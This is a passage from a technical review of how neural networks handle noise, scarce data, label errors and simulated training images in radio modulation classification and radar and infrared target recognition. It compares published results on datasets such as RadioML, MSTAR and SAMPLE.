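Jafarigol, Alaghband and colleagues (2025), in *AI/ML-Based Automatic Modulation Recognition*, retrained nine published networks under the same conditions. The networks' average accuracies ranged from 47.0% to 59.8%, and all nine stayed below 30% at signal-to-noise ratios from −20 to −12 dB. Adding recurrent layers, which pass information along the sequence of samples, raised the best network from 59.8% to 65.8%. Without those layers, the same network reached 63% when the training set left out signals at −20 dB. Those signals contain almost no evidence for their labels, so a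 network trained on them may learn accidental patterns in the noise.

The strongest low-SNR result comes from a method that doesn't use a neural network. Yu, Chen and Kuo (2026), in *Automatic Modulation Classification via Green Machine Learning*, treat each signal as a graph. Each sample is a point linked to the samples before and after it and to those with similar values. The method summarises the pattern of links in a set of statistics and passes them, with more conventional features, to decision trees that specialise in different SNR ranges. It scored 43.4% from −20 to −2 dB, compared with 32.6% to 36.9% for four neural networks. Yin and colleagues' 33.6% is for a slightly easier range that includes 0 dB.

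At least 6.5 points of the networks' low-SNR error were therefore avoidable. The graph method was less accurate on strong signals, scoring 88.8% from 0 to 18 dB against 93.4% for the best network. Its overall accuracy was 66.1%, and nobody has shown how much of the remaining 34% error a better method could remove.

An unsuitable first processing step can discard information that was present in the signal. *Bit-Accurate FPGA Evaluation of Learned Feature Gating* (2026) tests a compact classifier that reduces each signal to coarse spectral energy and simple statistics. Its accuracy averages about 20% at signal-to-noise ratios from −20 to −2 dB, and it recognises only 18.8% of QAM64 signals even when they are strong. Several of the networks that Jafarigol and colleagues retrained recognised more than 50% of QAM64 signals, even with the weakest signals included in the average.

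Denoising can help when a classifier leaves some of the information in a signal unused. In *Cross-Validated Cross-Channel Self-Attention and Denoising for Automatic Modulation Classification*, Suman and Qu (2026) built a network with layers that learn which small values to suppress. They tested it on RadioML 2018.01A, which has 24 modulation types and 1,024 samples per signal. At signal-to-noise ratios between −8 and +2 dB, the network improved on three earlier ones by 3%, 2.3% and 14%. Denoising added no information to the recordings, so the earlier networks must have left some of it unused.

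How hard signals are to classify depends as much on the choice of signal types as on the noise. In *An Uncertainty-Driven Hybrid Deep Learning Approach for Broad-Coverage RF Modulation Recognition* (2026), a CNN is right 64.7% of the time at an SNR of −5 dB on a different set of 14 signal types. *Biologically Inspired Radio Signal Feature Extraction with Sparse Denoising Autoencoders* (2016) cites a classifier that separates BPSK from QPSK 97.5% of the time at −3 dB but needs 7 dB to reach 99% on a set of QAM types.

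### Comparison with the best possible classifier

That classifier uses likelihoods, which can give the exact limit for simulated signals. For each modulation type, it measures the distance from each received symbol to every value that type could produce. It converts each distance into a probability using the noise level, averages over the possible values, and multiplies the results for all the symbols. It then chooses the type with the largest product.

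Suppose the received value is 0.9, and the transmitter uses either two levels (−1 and 1) or four (−1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34). If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, the value is 1.43 times as likely with two levels as with four. Ten such symbols would make the odds about 37 to 1 in favor of two levels. If the standard deviation is 2, the ratio is 0.997, so the symbol provides almost no evidence either way.

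*Asymptotic Properties of Likelihood Based Linear Modulation Classification Systems* (Ozdemir, Varshney and colleagues, 2012) proved that the error of one likelihood-based classifier falls to zero as the number of observations grows, but a short signal provides too few observations for that. The calculation also requires the noise level and how the signal changed on its way to the receiver. *Maximum Likelihood Distillation for Robust Modulation Classification* (Maroto, Bovet and Frossard, 2022) reports that even small errors in these values badly damage the classifier's performance. When the values are unknown, the best classifier has to average over every possible combination, which takes far more computation. This makes the exact limit hard to establish for RadioML, where fading and frequency errors vary.

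CNNs come fairly close to the limit in simpler simulations. *Automatic Modulation Classification* (2018) finds that a CNN approximates the optimal likelihood classifier more closely than a feature-based method does, and runs 40 to 1,700 times faster. The network received an SNR estimate and one sample per symbol, so earlier processing had already solved part of the problem.

Maroto and colleagues used the likelihoods for training instead. An ordinary label assigns a QPSK signal a 100% probability of being QPSK, even if noise has made another type equally plausible. Replacing these labels with the calculated probabilities raised a CNN's accuracy on 20 signal types from 85.9% to 86.6%, at SNRs from −6 to 18 dB. With fading added, accuracy was 78.3% using ordinary labels and 78.4% using the probabilities. Overconfident labels therefore caused little of the error in these tests, and the unknown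 fading caused much more.

### Comparison with the matched filter

When the exact shape of the signal is known and the noise is Gaussian and independent between samples, the best detection method is to multiply each sample by the corresponding value of the expected signal, add the products and compare the total with a threshold. This is a matched filter, and *Generalized Approach to Matched Filtering using Neural Networks* (2021) explains why no other rule finds more signals at the same false-alarm rate. The multiplication and addition are the same as one step of a convolution whose filter is a copy of the signal, so a CNN with a large enough filter could in principle learn the matched filter.

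Gravitational-wave astronomy allows unusually clean comparisons between CNNs and the matched filter, because physicists can calculate the expected signals and add them to simulated noise. In *Matching matched filtering with deep networks for gravitational-wave astronomy* (2017), a CNN found the brief signals of merging black holes about as well as the matched filter did. The networks in *Deep-Learning Continuous Gravitational Waves* (Dreissigacker and Prix, 2020) did less well on longer, fainter signals. They came fairly close to the matched filter when the signals lasted about a day, but lost sensitivity rapidly at higher frequencies when the signals lasted 11.6 days.

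Joshi and Prix (2023), in *Novel neural-network architecture for continuous gravitational waves*, traced the problem to the design of the network. They simulated ten days of a steady tone from a spinning neutron star. The Earth's motion spreads such a tone over many narrow frequency bands. The signal was strong enough for a matched filter to find it 90% of the time at a 1% false-alarm rate, but it left no visible trace in the spectrogram. After 76 hours of training, a standard image-recognition CNN had learned to detect the tone only at 20 Hz, where it spread the least, and had learned essentially nothing at 100 Hz and above.

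They attribute the standard network's failure at 100 Hz and above to the design of image networks, which use small filters to find locally strong features and then pool the results. In this spectrogram no small patch stands out from the noise, and pooling discards the weak evidence before later layers can add it up. They built a CNN without pooling, whose first filters span 313 frequency bands, enough to cover the widest daily spread of the signal. After 4 to 32 hours of training, it was as sensitive as the matched filter. The standard network's failure was therefore avoidable, even though its results looked like those of a network at the limit set by noise. A faint, wavering propeller line in a sonar spectrogram poses a similar problem, although ocean noise is less regular than the simulated noise.

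Each of those networks looked for one known tone. In *Large-kernel convolutional neural networks for wide parameter-space searches of continuous gravitational waves*, Joshi and Prix (2024) applied the design to signals from unknown directions and at unknown frequencies. Their networks found 6.5 to 38 percentage points more of the signals than the 2020 networks did in searches of the whole sky, and 1.5 to 59.4 points more in searches of a known direction. The earlier networks were therefore unnecessarily missing at least that share of the signals.

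A matched filter loses its guarantee when the signal or noise departs from its assumptions. In *Learning to Detect with Constant False Alarm Rate* (2022), small neural networks without convolution match a classical detector in Gaussian noise and outperform it in non-Gaussian noise. But the ordinary network's false-alarm rate changes with the noise level, which could overwhelm an operator with alarms in some conditions. Penalizing these changes during training keeps the rate nearly constant.

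*Detecting radar targets swarms in range profiles* (Bauw, 2026) tested a matched filter with an adaptive threshold against another non-convolutional network, on simulated radar echoes from many close targets. The matched filter was not optimal here because the echoes overlapped and some had distorted frequencies. It found 14.7% of the targets. The network found 12.6% after training on a narrow set of examples and 17.6% after training on a more varied set, with far fewer false alarms than the matched filter both times. On the weakest echoes, however, the matched filter found 12.2% of the targets, while the network with the more varied training found only 7.5%. Those echoes had a fifth of the amplitude of the weakest ones in the training set, and Bauw expects that more varied training data would probably correct this.

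## Speckle, distant targets and missing pixels

Speckle is non-Gaussian noise that multiplies the signal, whereas the matched filter is designed for Gaussian noise that adds to it. Doubling a radar's transmitted power therefore doubles both the average brightness of a field and the strength of its grain, so the image looks as rough as before. Images also lose information when a distant target covers only a few pixels, or when some pixels are missing. Averaging neighbouring pixels is the simplest way to reduce noise, but it can erase a small target.

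### Speckle and the number of looks

Speckle occurs because small echoes, from stones or blades of grass, reinforce one another in some pixels and nearly cancel in others. *Noise-Aware and Dynamically Adaptive Federated Defense Framework for SAR Image Target Recognition* (2026) describes this variation with a Gamma distribution. In a single-look image, where brightness is the power of one set of echoes, the standard deviation of brightness equals the mean. Even on uniform ground, about 5% of its pixels are more than three times as bright as the average, and nearly 10% are less than a tenth as bright as the average.

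Averaging *L* independent looks at the same scene leaves the mean unchanged and divides the standard deviation by √*L*, so four looks halve the ratio of standard deviation to mean. Treating the mean as signal and the standard deviation as noise gives an SNR of 0 dB for one look and 6 dB for four, regardless of the radar's power. In a patch of 128 by 128 independent pixels, about 816 would exceed three times the mean with one look, and about 38 with four.

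The looks usually come from a single recording. Software splits the flight path into four shorter sections and forms an image from each, but a shorter path gives a coarser image. If a radar's full resolution is 0.3 m, each image would have a resolution of 1.2 m along the flight path, and a seven-metre vehicle would span about six cells in that direction instead of 23. A second pass along exactly the same track would keep the full resolution but repeat nearly the same speckle.

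Most noise tests on MSTAR don't add speckle. According to *Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition*, researchers typically add Gaussian noise to simulate corruption. Gaussian noise has the same strength everywhere, so it fills in the dark shadow behind a vehicle, whereas speckle leaves shadows dark and varies most where the image is brightest. The MSTAR images already contain real speckle, so adding Gaussian noise makes them resemble images from a radar with a poor receiver more than images with worse speckle.

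Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf compared published results on these tests. The most accurate method had a negligible lead over the other top methods. It combined two older techniques, one that describes a target as a set of bright reflecting points and one that rebuilds the target's image from a few training images. The lowest SNR in the tests, −10 dB, is less severe than it sounds if it is an average over the whole image. If 1% of the pixels contain nearly all the target's power, the SNR within those pixels is about 10 dB.

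### What smoothing does to a small target

A 3 by 3 averaging filter replaces each pixel with the mean of the nine pixels in the block around it. If the noise is independent from pixel to pixel, its standard deviation falls to a third. A vehicle that fills the block keeps its brightness, so its contrast relative to the noise triples. A one-pixel target supplies only one of the nine values, so its contrast with the background falls to a ninth, and its contrast relative to the noise falls to a third.

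Suppose a one-pixel target is six standard deviations above the background in a thermal image of 640 by 512 pixels. Noise alone would almost never reach that level. Averaging each pixel with its eight neighbours leaves the target two standard deviations above the background, and noise pushes about 7,500 other pixels at least as high. Three pixels is the break-even size, and averaging makes smaller targets harder to see. A median filter, which keeps the middle one of the nine values, removes almost every trace of an isolated target of four pixels or fewer.

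A CNN can learn better filters than these. For example, a filter with a weight of 1 in the centre and −1/8 at each of the eight surrounding positions subtracts the local background. It keeps the full height of a one-pixel target and increases the noise by only 6%.

Pooling is more of a problem. If a network averages each 2 by 2 block, a one-pixel target loses three-quarters of its height while the noise falls by half, so the target's height relative to the noise halves. After five rounds, that ratio is 1/32 of its original value. Keeping the largest value in each block preserves the target's height but also selects the brightest speckle. On single-look ground with an average brightness of 1, the brightest of four pixels averages 2.1. Five rounds reduce 1,024 pixels to one number, and the brightest of that many ground pixels averages 7.5. A one-pixel target five times as bright as the ground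 would usually disappear, unless the filters between the pooling steps had already suppressed the background.

Networks for small infrared targets are designed to keep the full resolution for longer. Some pool less often, while others carry the detailed outputs of early layers past the pooling steps and combine them with later outputs, which draw on more of the surrounding image. These networks commonly label each pixel as target or background, so they have to locate a target accurately as well as detect it.

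Pooling still helps with targets that are off centre. In *Training Convolutional Neural Networks for Translational Invariance on SAR ATR*, Malmgren-Hansen, Engholm and Pedersen moved targets systematically across simple simulated radar images. The CNN was quite robust to these shifts, while other classifiers were very sensitive to even small ones.

Lin, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *FSCE*, tried to protect small details in radar images of ships. They warn that convolution can dilute a weak reflection of a few pixels by mixing it with its surroundings. Their network sends half of its early feature maps through a Haar wavelet transform, which replaces each 2 by 2 block with its average and three differences. If one pixel is 8 and the other three are 0, the average and all three differences are 2. The average alone loses most of the target, but the four numbers are enough to reconstruct the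 block exactly.

This module worked best after the first group of layers, where the network classified 89.3% of the images in the FUSARShip dataset correctly. Accuracy was 84.0% with the module after the second group and 82.5% after the fourth. Lin and colleagues explain that the later layers no longer hold the fine detail the module needs. That is plausible, but the test had only about 206 images, so the difference between 89.3% and 84.0% is eleven images. On the OpenSARShip dataset, the first position was again the best, but the fourth was better than the second.

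### Distant and poorly resolved targets

The same experiments suggest how much resolution matters. Lin and colleagues trained their network to sort ships into the same four types in both datasets. The FUSARShip images have a resolution of about 1.1 by 1.7 m, while the OpenSARShip images have a resolution of about 22 m in at least one direction. Accuracy was 89.3% on the sharper images and 76.4% on the coarser ones, although the coarser set had twice as many images. Always choosing the most common type would have been correct 45% and 43% of the time, respectively. The satellites and ships also differed between the datasets, so resolution may not explain the whole gap.

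Some networks scored far below what the coarse images allowed. ConvNeXt-v2, a modern CNN, scored 99.4% on MSTAR and 86.4% on the sharper ship images, but only 50.5% on the coarser ones. DenseNet-121, an older CNN, scored lower on MSTAR, at 94.8%, but reached 75.7% on the coarser ship images. At least 25 points of ConvNeXt-v2's error were therefore avoidable, and choosing between the two networks by MSTAR score would have meant choosing the worse one for this task.

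The usual resolution tests on MSTAR are much less demanding. Even at their coarsest resolution, 0.7 m, a seven-metre vehicle spans ten cells. Most of the methods that Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf compared scored around 95% in these tests, and one CNN scored 100%.

An older infrared experiment came closer to the conditions of long-range surveillance. *Classifying Objects in LWIR Imagery via CNNs* (Rodger, Connor and Robertson, 2016) used recordings from a high-quality thermal camera made by the defence company Thales. The dataset contained about 11,000 objects cut from these recordings, each resized to 256 by 256 pixels. The six classes were people, land vehicles, helicopters, aeroplanes, drones and false alarms, such as bushes and the edges of clouds. A CNN with five rounds of pooling correctly classified 97.7% of 1,000 test images.

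The researchers then connected the CNN to a detector and ran both on whole video sequences. In one, a person walked towards the camera along a country road, and the CNN labelled 97.2% of 2,800 detections correctly. In another, filmed at much longer range, it labelled 54% of 2,400 correctly. It labelled 1,037 of the 1,038 land-vehicle detections as drones and the other as a false alarm. These errors all came from one sequence, so they are closer to a single repeated mistake than to a thousand independent ones. The CNN could tell that the distant object was a target but got its type wrong, and it still recognised 95% of the false alarms.

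Rodger and colleagues responded by adding a seventh class, "long-range target", and retraining the network with small, blurred examples. They tested it on new footage of a rural area.

| Actual object | Detections | Correct type | "Long-range target" | Other wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land vehicle | 5,146 | 0 | 4,701 | 445 |
| Helicopter | 773 | 749 | 0 | 24 |
| False alarm | 2,831 | 2,696 | 50 | 85 |

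Accuracy was 39.4% because the network did not classify any land vehicle correctly. Counting "long-range target" as a correct answer for those vehicles raises accuracy to 93.1%. That label would help an operator decide where to point a more powerful camera, but not whether to open fire.

Rodger and colleagues attribute the failure to low signal quality at long range. But their experiment can't establish that the pixels contained too little information, because the network had been trained with the new class to label faint vehicles "long-range targets". A fairer test would have been to train it on distant vehicles labelled by type. If it still failed, a trained observer could have tried to identify the vehicles in the same enlarged images, without seeing the rest of the video.

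They also combined each detection's scores with those of earlier detections at nearly the same place in the picture, which raised accuracy by only 0.1 to 1.3 percentage points. Combining frames corrects errors that vary from one frame to the next, but here the network repeated the same mistake, often with a score above 90%. Enlarging each target to 256 by 256 pixels did not help, because it added no detail.

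### Missing pixels

Pixels can go missing when parts of a detector are damaged or something blocks the view. Marquard, Wright and Marcia (2022), in *Image classification and training with severe data loss*, studied this with a small CNN and MNIST, a dataset of 70,000 handwritten digits in images of 28 by 28 pixels. The CNN's accuracy was 98% on intact images and fell by about 20% when the researchers set a random 20% of the pixels to zero, although a person could still read the digits easily.

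The damaged images therefore still contained enough information, but the network failed to use it. One likely reason is that missing pixels were set to zero, which is also the value of the black background. A missing pixel inside a white stroke looks like a real gap and creates edges that the first layer's filters detect. In a radar image, a missing pixel could similarly look like shadow. A second input that marks the missing pixels would remove this ambiguity.

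Marquard and colleagues instead trained new networks on images with missing pixels. They removed scattered pixels, 3 by 3 blocks, rows or columns, and chose new positions in each round of training. Networks trained on these random patterns performed much better on other patterns of missing pixels than networks trained on fixed stripes or checkerboards.

Some networks trained with missing pixels set to zero handled other patterns of zeros well, but failed when the missing pixels took random values. Training with random values worked better, and some of those networks handled both kinds of damage. Training on a mixture of zeros and random values worked best. Those networks kept a high precision for each digit even with 70% of the pixels missing, but did less well when the two kinds of damage were combined in other ways. On intact images, the networks trained with missing pixels were as accurate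 as the original network.

These gains depend on the redundancy of the digits, whose strokes typically cover 100 pixels or more. A one-pixel target has no redundancy, so if 20% of the pixels fail at random, it disappears from one image in five, and those misses are part of the Bayes error.

### Training with noise

Noise that was absent from a network's training data hides information and produces patterns that the network has not learned to ignore. Training with similar noise can fix only the second problem. Both problems probably contributed to the accuracy loss that Yin and colleagues found when they added noise to the radio CNN's test signals.

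*Defect Detection in Magnetic Systems Using U-Net and Statistical Measures* (2026), a comparison from outside the military field, uses a U-Net (a CNN that marks regions in an image) to find irregular areas in magnetic materials. Once the noise was more than weak, training on the same kind of noise as in the test became critical, both for added Gaussian noise and for multiplicative speckle. The strongest speckle had a variance of 1, the same relative strength as in a single-look radar image. At that level, networks trained on matching noise still scored about 0.73 or more on the Dice measure (where 1 means that the marked and true regions overlap perfectly), but only with some measurements of one component of the magnetisation. With another component, performance fell much faster, and matching the noise in training could not make up for the weaker evidence.

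Lin and colleagues multiplied their radar training images by artificial speckle equivalent to five looks, which has a standard deviation of about 45% of its mean. In an image that already has single-look speckle, this raises the ratio of standard deviation to mean from 1 to only about 1.18. They also cropped, rotated and blurred the training images, so their final scores do not isolate the benefit of the added speckle.

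Training on poor images may also reduce accuracy on good ones. Marquard and colleagues found no such loss with digits, but after Rodger and colleagues added the long-range examples to their thermal-camera training data, accuracy on the six original classes fell from 97.7% to 94.8%. The network assigned only four of the 820 test images from those classes to the new class. Most of the additional errors were confusions among the old classes, including ten drones that the network rejected as false alarms. The two tests used different images, and each network was trained once, so chance may explain part of the fall.

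A network may also memorise the speckle in its training images, which does not help it classify new ones. *Light-ResKAN* argues that networks with many weights are especially prone to this. Its own network, with 0.82 million weights, scored 99.1% on MSTAR, while VGG16, a CNN with 134 million, scored 96.6%. But a CNN with 0.05 million weights scored 82.5%. On a set of ship, land and sea images, VGG16 reached 90.7% and a network with 0.52 million weights reached 78.1%. Reducing the number of weights therefore does not reliably protect against speckle.

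### Removing noise before classification

A denoising filter must separate noise from real detail. *Noise-Aware and Dynamically Adaptive Federated Defense Framework for SAR Image Target Recognition* explains that traditional speckle filters are often based on the assumption that noise is uniform across the image, although real speckle varies. A filter strong enough to smooth a field may blur the bright points that distinguish one vehicle from another, while a gentler filter preserves those points but leaves more speckle around them.

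Learned filters can adapt to the image, but the measured gains are modest. Lin and colleagues' basic network scored 83.0% on the sharper ship images and 72.2% on the coarser ones without a filtering module. Adding the module raised these scores to 84.5% and 74.8%, or about three more correct answers out of 206 and eleven out of 424. Also training the network to imitate a bigger one's outputs raised the scores to 89.3% and 76.4%, a larger gain than the module's on the sharper images but a smaller one on the coarser ones. The test images contained only their original speckle, which is the kind of noise the network had trained on, so these gains may not carry over to noise from a failing receiver or a jammer, which would have different statistics.

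## Too few real examples, wrong labels and simulated substitutes

Real military images are hard to collect and label, so a network may have to learn from very few images or from some that are mislabeled. Simulated radar images are easy to produce and have correct labels, but a network trained on them may fail on measured images.

### Why military examples are scarce

An army can collect radar images of its own tanks, but not easily of an opponent's. Kim, Jang and colleagues write in *Soft Segmented Randomization* (2024) that collecting radar images of foreign tanks and aircraft directly is nearly impossible. *SARATR-X* (2024), which trains a general-purpose network for radar images, says that privacy and security concerns keep many existing images out of public datasets.

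*Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (Camus, Monteux and colleagues, 2026) argues that nobody can measure every combination of viewing angle, vehicle configuration and surroundings. Imaging a single vehicle at every degree of heading and three depression angles would take 1,080 images. Including twelve turret positions, fuel drums on or off, and four kinds of ground would raise that to 103,680. MSTAR has fewer than 300 training images of each vehicle.

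The shortage is usually worse for some vehicle types than for others, and this imbalance can further reduce accuracy on the types with fewer images. Shaya tested vehicles at an angle 45° away from their nearest training images. Accuracy on these vehicles was 22.4% when no type had training images at the test angle, but only 9.0% when most of the other types did, because the network classified most of the test images as those other types. Collecting more images of friendly vehicles could therefore make a network worse at recognising enemy ones.

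### How a network fits a small training set

ResNet-18, a CNN common in this research, has about 11 million weights. With two images of each of ten vehicle types, only 20 examples are available to set them. Many different combinations of weights label all 20 correctly, including some that rely on accidental features.

Suppose a training set contains two tanks and two trucks, and each of 1,000 irrelevant features has an independent 50% chance of appearing in each image. The chance that a given feature perfectly separates the tanks from the trucks is one in eight, so about 125 will. With ten tanks and ten trucks, the chance falls to one in 524,288, and probably none of the 1,000 will. A network can reach almost zero training loss in both cases, so we can't tell from the loss whether it has learned anything useful.

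Repeated images of one vehicle are less useful than images of different vehicles, in training as in testing. A network trained on ten images of one tank beside the same hedge can still rely on accidental features, such as the hedge, so images of a second tank are more useful. Similarly, a recording of a new ship is usually more useful than another hour of one already in the dataset.

### Radar results with few examples

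In *Consistency-Regularized GAN for Few-Shot SAR Target Recognition*, Zhai, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained networks on two, four or eight MSTAR images of each of the ten vehicle types. ResNet-18 scored 33%, 40% and 58%. ConvNeXt, the CNN family Shaya used to reach 99.1% with the full training set, scored 27%, 30% and 39%.

They then trained a generative adversarial network on the same few images. In this kind of network, a generator produces images and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones, and the two improve by competing. They used the generator to produce 5,000 unlabelled images and pre-trained a CNN on them to give similar outputs for two altered versions of one image and different outputs for different images. They then trained the CNN on the few real images and their labels.

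| Labelled images per type | ResNet-18, real images only | Generated images first | Other radar images first (*SARATR-X*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | – | 85.2% |
| 2 | 33.2% | 47.2% | 91.4% |
| 4 | 40.0% | 60.1% | – |
| 5 | – | – | 95.9% |
| 8 | 58.3% | 71.2% | – |

The generated images contain no information about the vehicles that was not in the 20 to 80 real images. Accuracy rose because the method made better use of those images and built in the researchers' knowledge that a cropped or flipped vehicle is still the same vehicle. Most of the gain did not depend on the new generator, since a much simpler generator reached 68.5% with eight images per type. A generator can also copy its few training images. One did so almost exactly on a set of ship images, and the classifier trained with its output scored 43.9%, compared with 51.6% using Zhai and colleagues' generator.

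Real radar images of other objects helped much more. Muzeau, Frontera-Pons and colleagues (2025), in *General Feature Extraction In SAR Target Classification*, pre-trained a network on 199,040 unlabelled images from a French airborne radar, none of which showed a military vehicle. They used the network to turn each MSTAR image into a list of numbers, then classified the image by finding the labelled images with the most similar lists. The method was 74% accurate with one labelled image per class and 95.9% with ten.

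A larger CNN, ResNet-34, scored only 52.2% when trained from scratch on the same ten images per class. A method that used standard statistics instead of a network to compress the images scored 70.2%, so at least 18 points of the CNN's error were avoidable. These scores cannot be compared with those in the table because the test had seven vehicles and a calibration object, which made up more than a quarter of the images and was easy to separate from the vehicles.

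*SARATR-X* pre-trained its network on about 187,000 radar images and reached 95.9% accuracy with five labelled images of each of ten vehicle types. The researchers removed the test images from the pre-training set, but it could still have contained unlabelled training images of the same vehicles. In tests with four vehicle types and five labelled images of each, the network scored 98.9% when only the depression angle changed, but 82.8% on different versions of the vehicles and 78.3% on different configurations. Pre-training therefore made up for a shortage of labels much better than for a shortage of different vehicles.

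A network does not need hundreds of labelled images of each vehicle if it is tested on those same vehicles. *An Interpretable Two-Stage Feature Decomposition Method for Deep Learning-based SAR ATR* (2025) reports 79% accuracy with five MSTAR images per type and more than 96% with 20 or more. The choice of network and training method can matter as much as the number of images. Kim and colleagues trained networks on 36 images per type, about one for every ten degrees of heading. MobileNet v2, a compact CNN, scored 42.5%, and AM-CNN, designed for radar, scored 86.5%. Randomly varying the background and noise in the training images raised these scores to 91.5% and 96.1%.

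All these MSTAR scores may partly reflect the ground around the vehicles, since Shaya's network still scored 73.3% when the central area containing the vehicle was blank.

### Random and systematic label errors

Suppose annotators mislabel 40% of the T-62 images in a set of ten vehicle types and label the other 60% correctly. If they spread the errors evenly over the other nine types, each wrong label appears on 4.4% of the T-62 images. If they always mistake the T-62 for the similar T-72, the same wrong label appears on 40%.

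The kind of labeling error affects how much data a learner needs. When annotators swap two equally common types at a rate *r*, the difference between the average images under the two labels shrinks to 1 − 2*r* times its true size. Measuring that difference equally well then takes 1/(1 − 2*r*)² times as many images, or 2.8 times as many at 20% and 25 times at 40%. At 50%, the labels don't distinguish the two types at all. Random errors among ten types shrink the difference only to 1 − 10*r*/9 times its true size, so a 40% error rate requires about three times as many images.

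*Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition*, an August 2025 study, measured both effects on MSTAR. The researchers changed a set share of the training labels but left the test labels correct. To simulate systematic errors, they mislabeled each type only as one similar type.

| Wrong training labels | Ordinary training | The study's method |
|---|---|---|
| Random, 20% | 86.4% | 99.1% |
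| Random, 40% | 77.9% | 98.1% |
| Random, 60% | 54.9% | 95.5% |
| Random, 80% | 29.1% | 80.2% |
| Systematic, 20% | 94.5% | 96.0% |
| Systematic, 30% | 84.8% | 93.6% |
| Systematic, 40% | 76.9% | 90.7% |
| Systematic, 50% | 71.5% | 85.8% |

The mislabelled data still contained most of the information that the ordinary network failed to use. At a random label-error rate of 40%, at least 20 percentage points of the network's error were avoidable. Systematic errors were harder to undo. The score of 85.8% at a 50% error rate implies that the researchers did not swap all ten types in pairs. If they had, no method could reliably have got more than about half the answers right.

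Networks usually learn patterns shared by many images before they memorise exceptions, so mislabelled images tend to have a higher loss early in training. For each type, the method fits two bell curves to the losses and treats images in the higher group as probably mislabelled. It replaces their labels with the networks' predictions, adjusted so that they are not concentrated in a few types. Two networks sort the images for each other, which makes each less likely to reinforce its own mistakes.

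The method also describes each target by 40 bright reflecting points, with seven numbers for each point, including its strength, position, length and direction. A small network compares neighbouring points, and the method combines the result with the features from a ResNet-18. At a label error rate of 40%, adding these scattering features raised accuracy from 96.4% to 98.1% for random errors and from 86.5% to 90.7% for systematic ones. Better label sorting and guessing contributed more, raising accuracy over the earlier method on which the study built from 94.0% to 96.4% for random errors and from 76.7% to 86.5% for systematic ones. But adding the scattering features to UNICON, another method for noisy labels, lowered its accuracy from 94.4% to 81.8% at a random error rate of 40%.

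Wrong labels also made unfamiliar vehicles harder to recognise. In one test, the networks trained on one version each of the T-72 and BMP-2, with 30% of the labels wrong, then had to recognise other versions. Ordinary training gave 58.2% accuracy, and the study's method gave 81.6%.

These experiments changed labels regardless of how difficult each image was. Real annotators probably make most of their mistakes on faint or partly hidden targets, and such images tend to have a high loss even when their labels are correct. Sorting by loss could therefore discard correct labels on the difficult images that are most useful for training. Zhai and colleagues' ship images contain another kind of error. Some show parts of several ships moored together but have only one label.

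Wrong labels in the test set distort the score. If 5% of the test labels are wrong, a network that identifies every target correctly will score only 95%.

### How software computes a radar image

A simulator starts with a three-dimensional model of the vehicle, made of flat facets. The user assigns a material to each facet and chooses the radar's position. The software traces rays from the radar as they bounce between the vehicle and the ground, and calculates the strength and phase of each echo that returns.

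Phase makes the result sensitive to small details. The MSTAR radar's wavelength is about 3 cm. Moving a part 7.5 mm farther away lengthens the round trip by 15 mm, or half a wavelength, so an echo that reinforced a neighbouring echo may cancel it instead.

Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SynSAR*, a simulator for civilian scenes, express the image in one formula:

*s*(*r*) = Σ *Aₙ* *h*(*r* − *rₙ*) + Σ *aₘ* *h*(*r* − *rₘ*) + *w*(*r*)

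*s*(*r*) is the signal at position *r* in the image. Each *Aₙ* is the strength and phase of an echo from a structure large enough to trace, such as a wall, and *rₙ* is the echo's position. Each *aₘ* is a random echo from roughness too fine to trace, at position *rₘ*. The function *h* spreads each point according to the radar's resolution, and *w* is receiver noise. The squared magnitude of *s* gives the brightness, and the random echoes produce the speckle. In a check of the speckle, the measured number of looks was 1.00 for simulated images that should have had one look and 9.07 for those that should have had nine.

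A real radar sends hundreds or thousands of pulses as it flies past. To save time, military simulators often trace the echoes from a single point in the middle of the flight path and place them directly in the image. In this mode, Salsa, a simulator from the French company Scalian, produces 21,600 images in about seven minutes on one graphics card. This mode leaves out effects that build up along the flight path, such as gradual changes in shadow and imperfect focus.

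Scalian's older simulator, MOCEM, has been in development for the French defence ministry for more than twenty years. It finds the flat plates and corners in the vehicle model that dominate the echo and calculates each one's contribution with a formula, instead of tracing rays. Simulating one image takes a few minutes.

### Where simulated and measured images differ

A network trained on simulated images can fail on measured ones because the two differ in the background, the speckle, the vehicle or its position in the image. Kim and colleagues found that the background in one widely used simulated dataset differed from the measured background in average brightness and speckle strength. The simulator had modelled the ground as a uniform rough surface. *Sim2Real SAR Image Restoration* (2026) used the MOCEM simulator to place vehicle models in forests, fields and airports, but the simulator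 calculated realistic radar echoes only for the vehicles.

The vehicle models can also be wrong. For *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models* (2022), Camus, Le Barbu and Monteux downloaded one model of each MSTAR vehicle from the internet and compared the models with photographs and manuals. The bulldozer was 30 cm too long, and its blade was raised instead of resting on the ground. The truck was 40 cm too long and had no winch. The T-72 lacked a fuel barrel, and its turret was turned the wrong way. The simulation also treated a wooden log on the air-defence gun as metal. An army modelling an enemy vehicle from photographs would probably make similar mistakes.

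### Why high scores on SAMPLE mislead

The Air Force Research Laboratory released the SAMPLE (Synthetic and Measured Paired Labeled Experiment) dataset in 2019. It pairs each measured image of a vehicle with a simulated one and covers ten vehicle types, five of which also appear in the standard MSTAR test. In the usual test, a network trains on 806 simulated images at depression angles of 14° to 16° and is then tested on 539 measured images at 17°. An ordinary ResNet-18 scores 63.8%. Earlier researchers raised this to 91.1% by adding noise to the images, randomly switching off parts of the network and softening the labels, and to almost 95% by averaging several networks.

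Camus and colleagues argued in 2022 that SAMPLE makes the task unrealistically easy. Its makers modelled the actual vehicles the radar had imaged, using notes and photographs from the measurement campaign to match each vehicle's equipment. The images span only 70° of heading, which leaves out direct views of the front, sides and rear. Each vehicle type appears in only one version. The makers also shifted each measured image to line the vehicle up with its simulated counterpart, which requires already knowing what the vehicle is.

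Camus and colleagues then removed two of these advantages by using the measured images without the shifts and adding other versions of the T-72 and BMP-2. The best result fell from 91.1% to 49.2%. Randomly shifting the training images helped, and one combination of methods reached 66.1%, compared with 89.5% on the original test. This 23-point fall understates the problem, because three-quarters of the simulated training images still came from closely matched vehicle models and the range of headings was still 70°.

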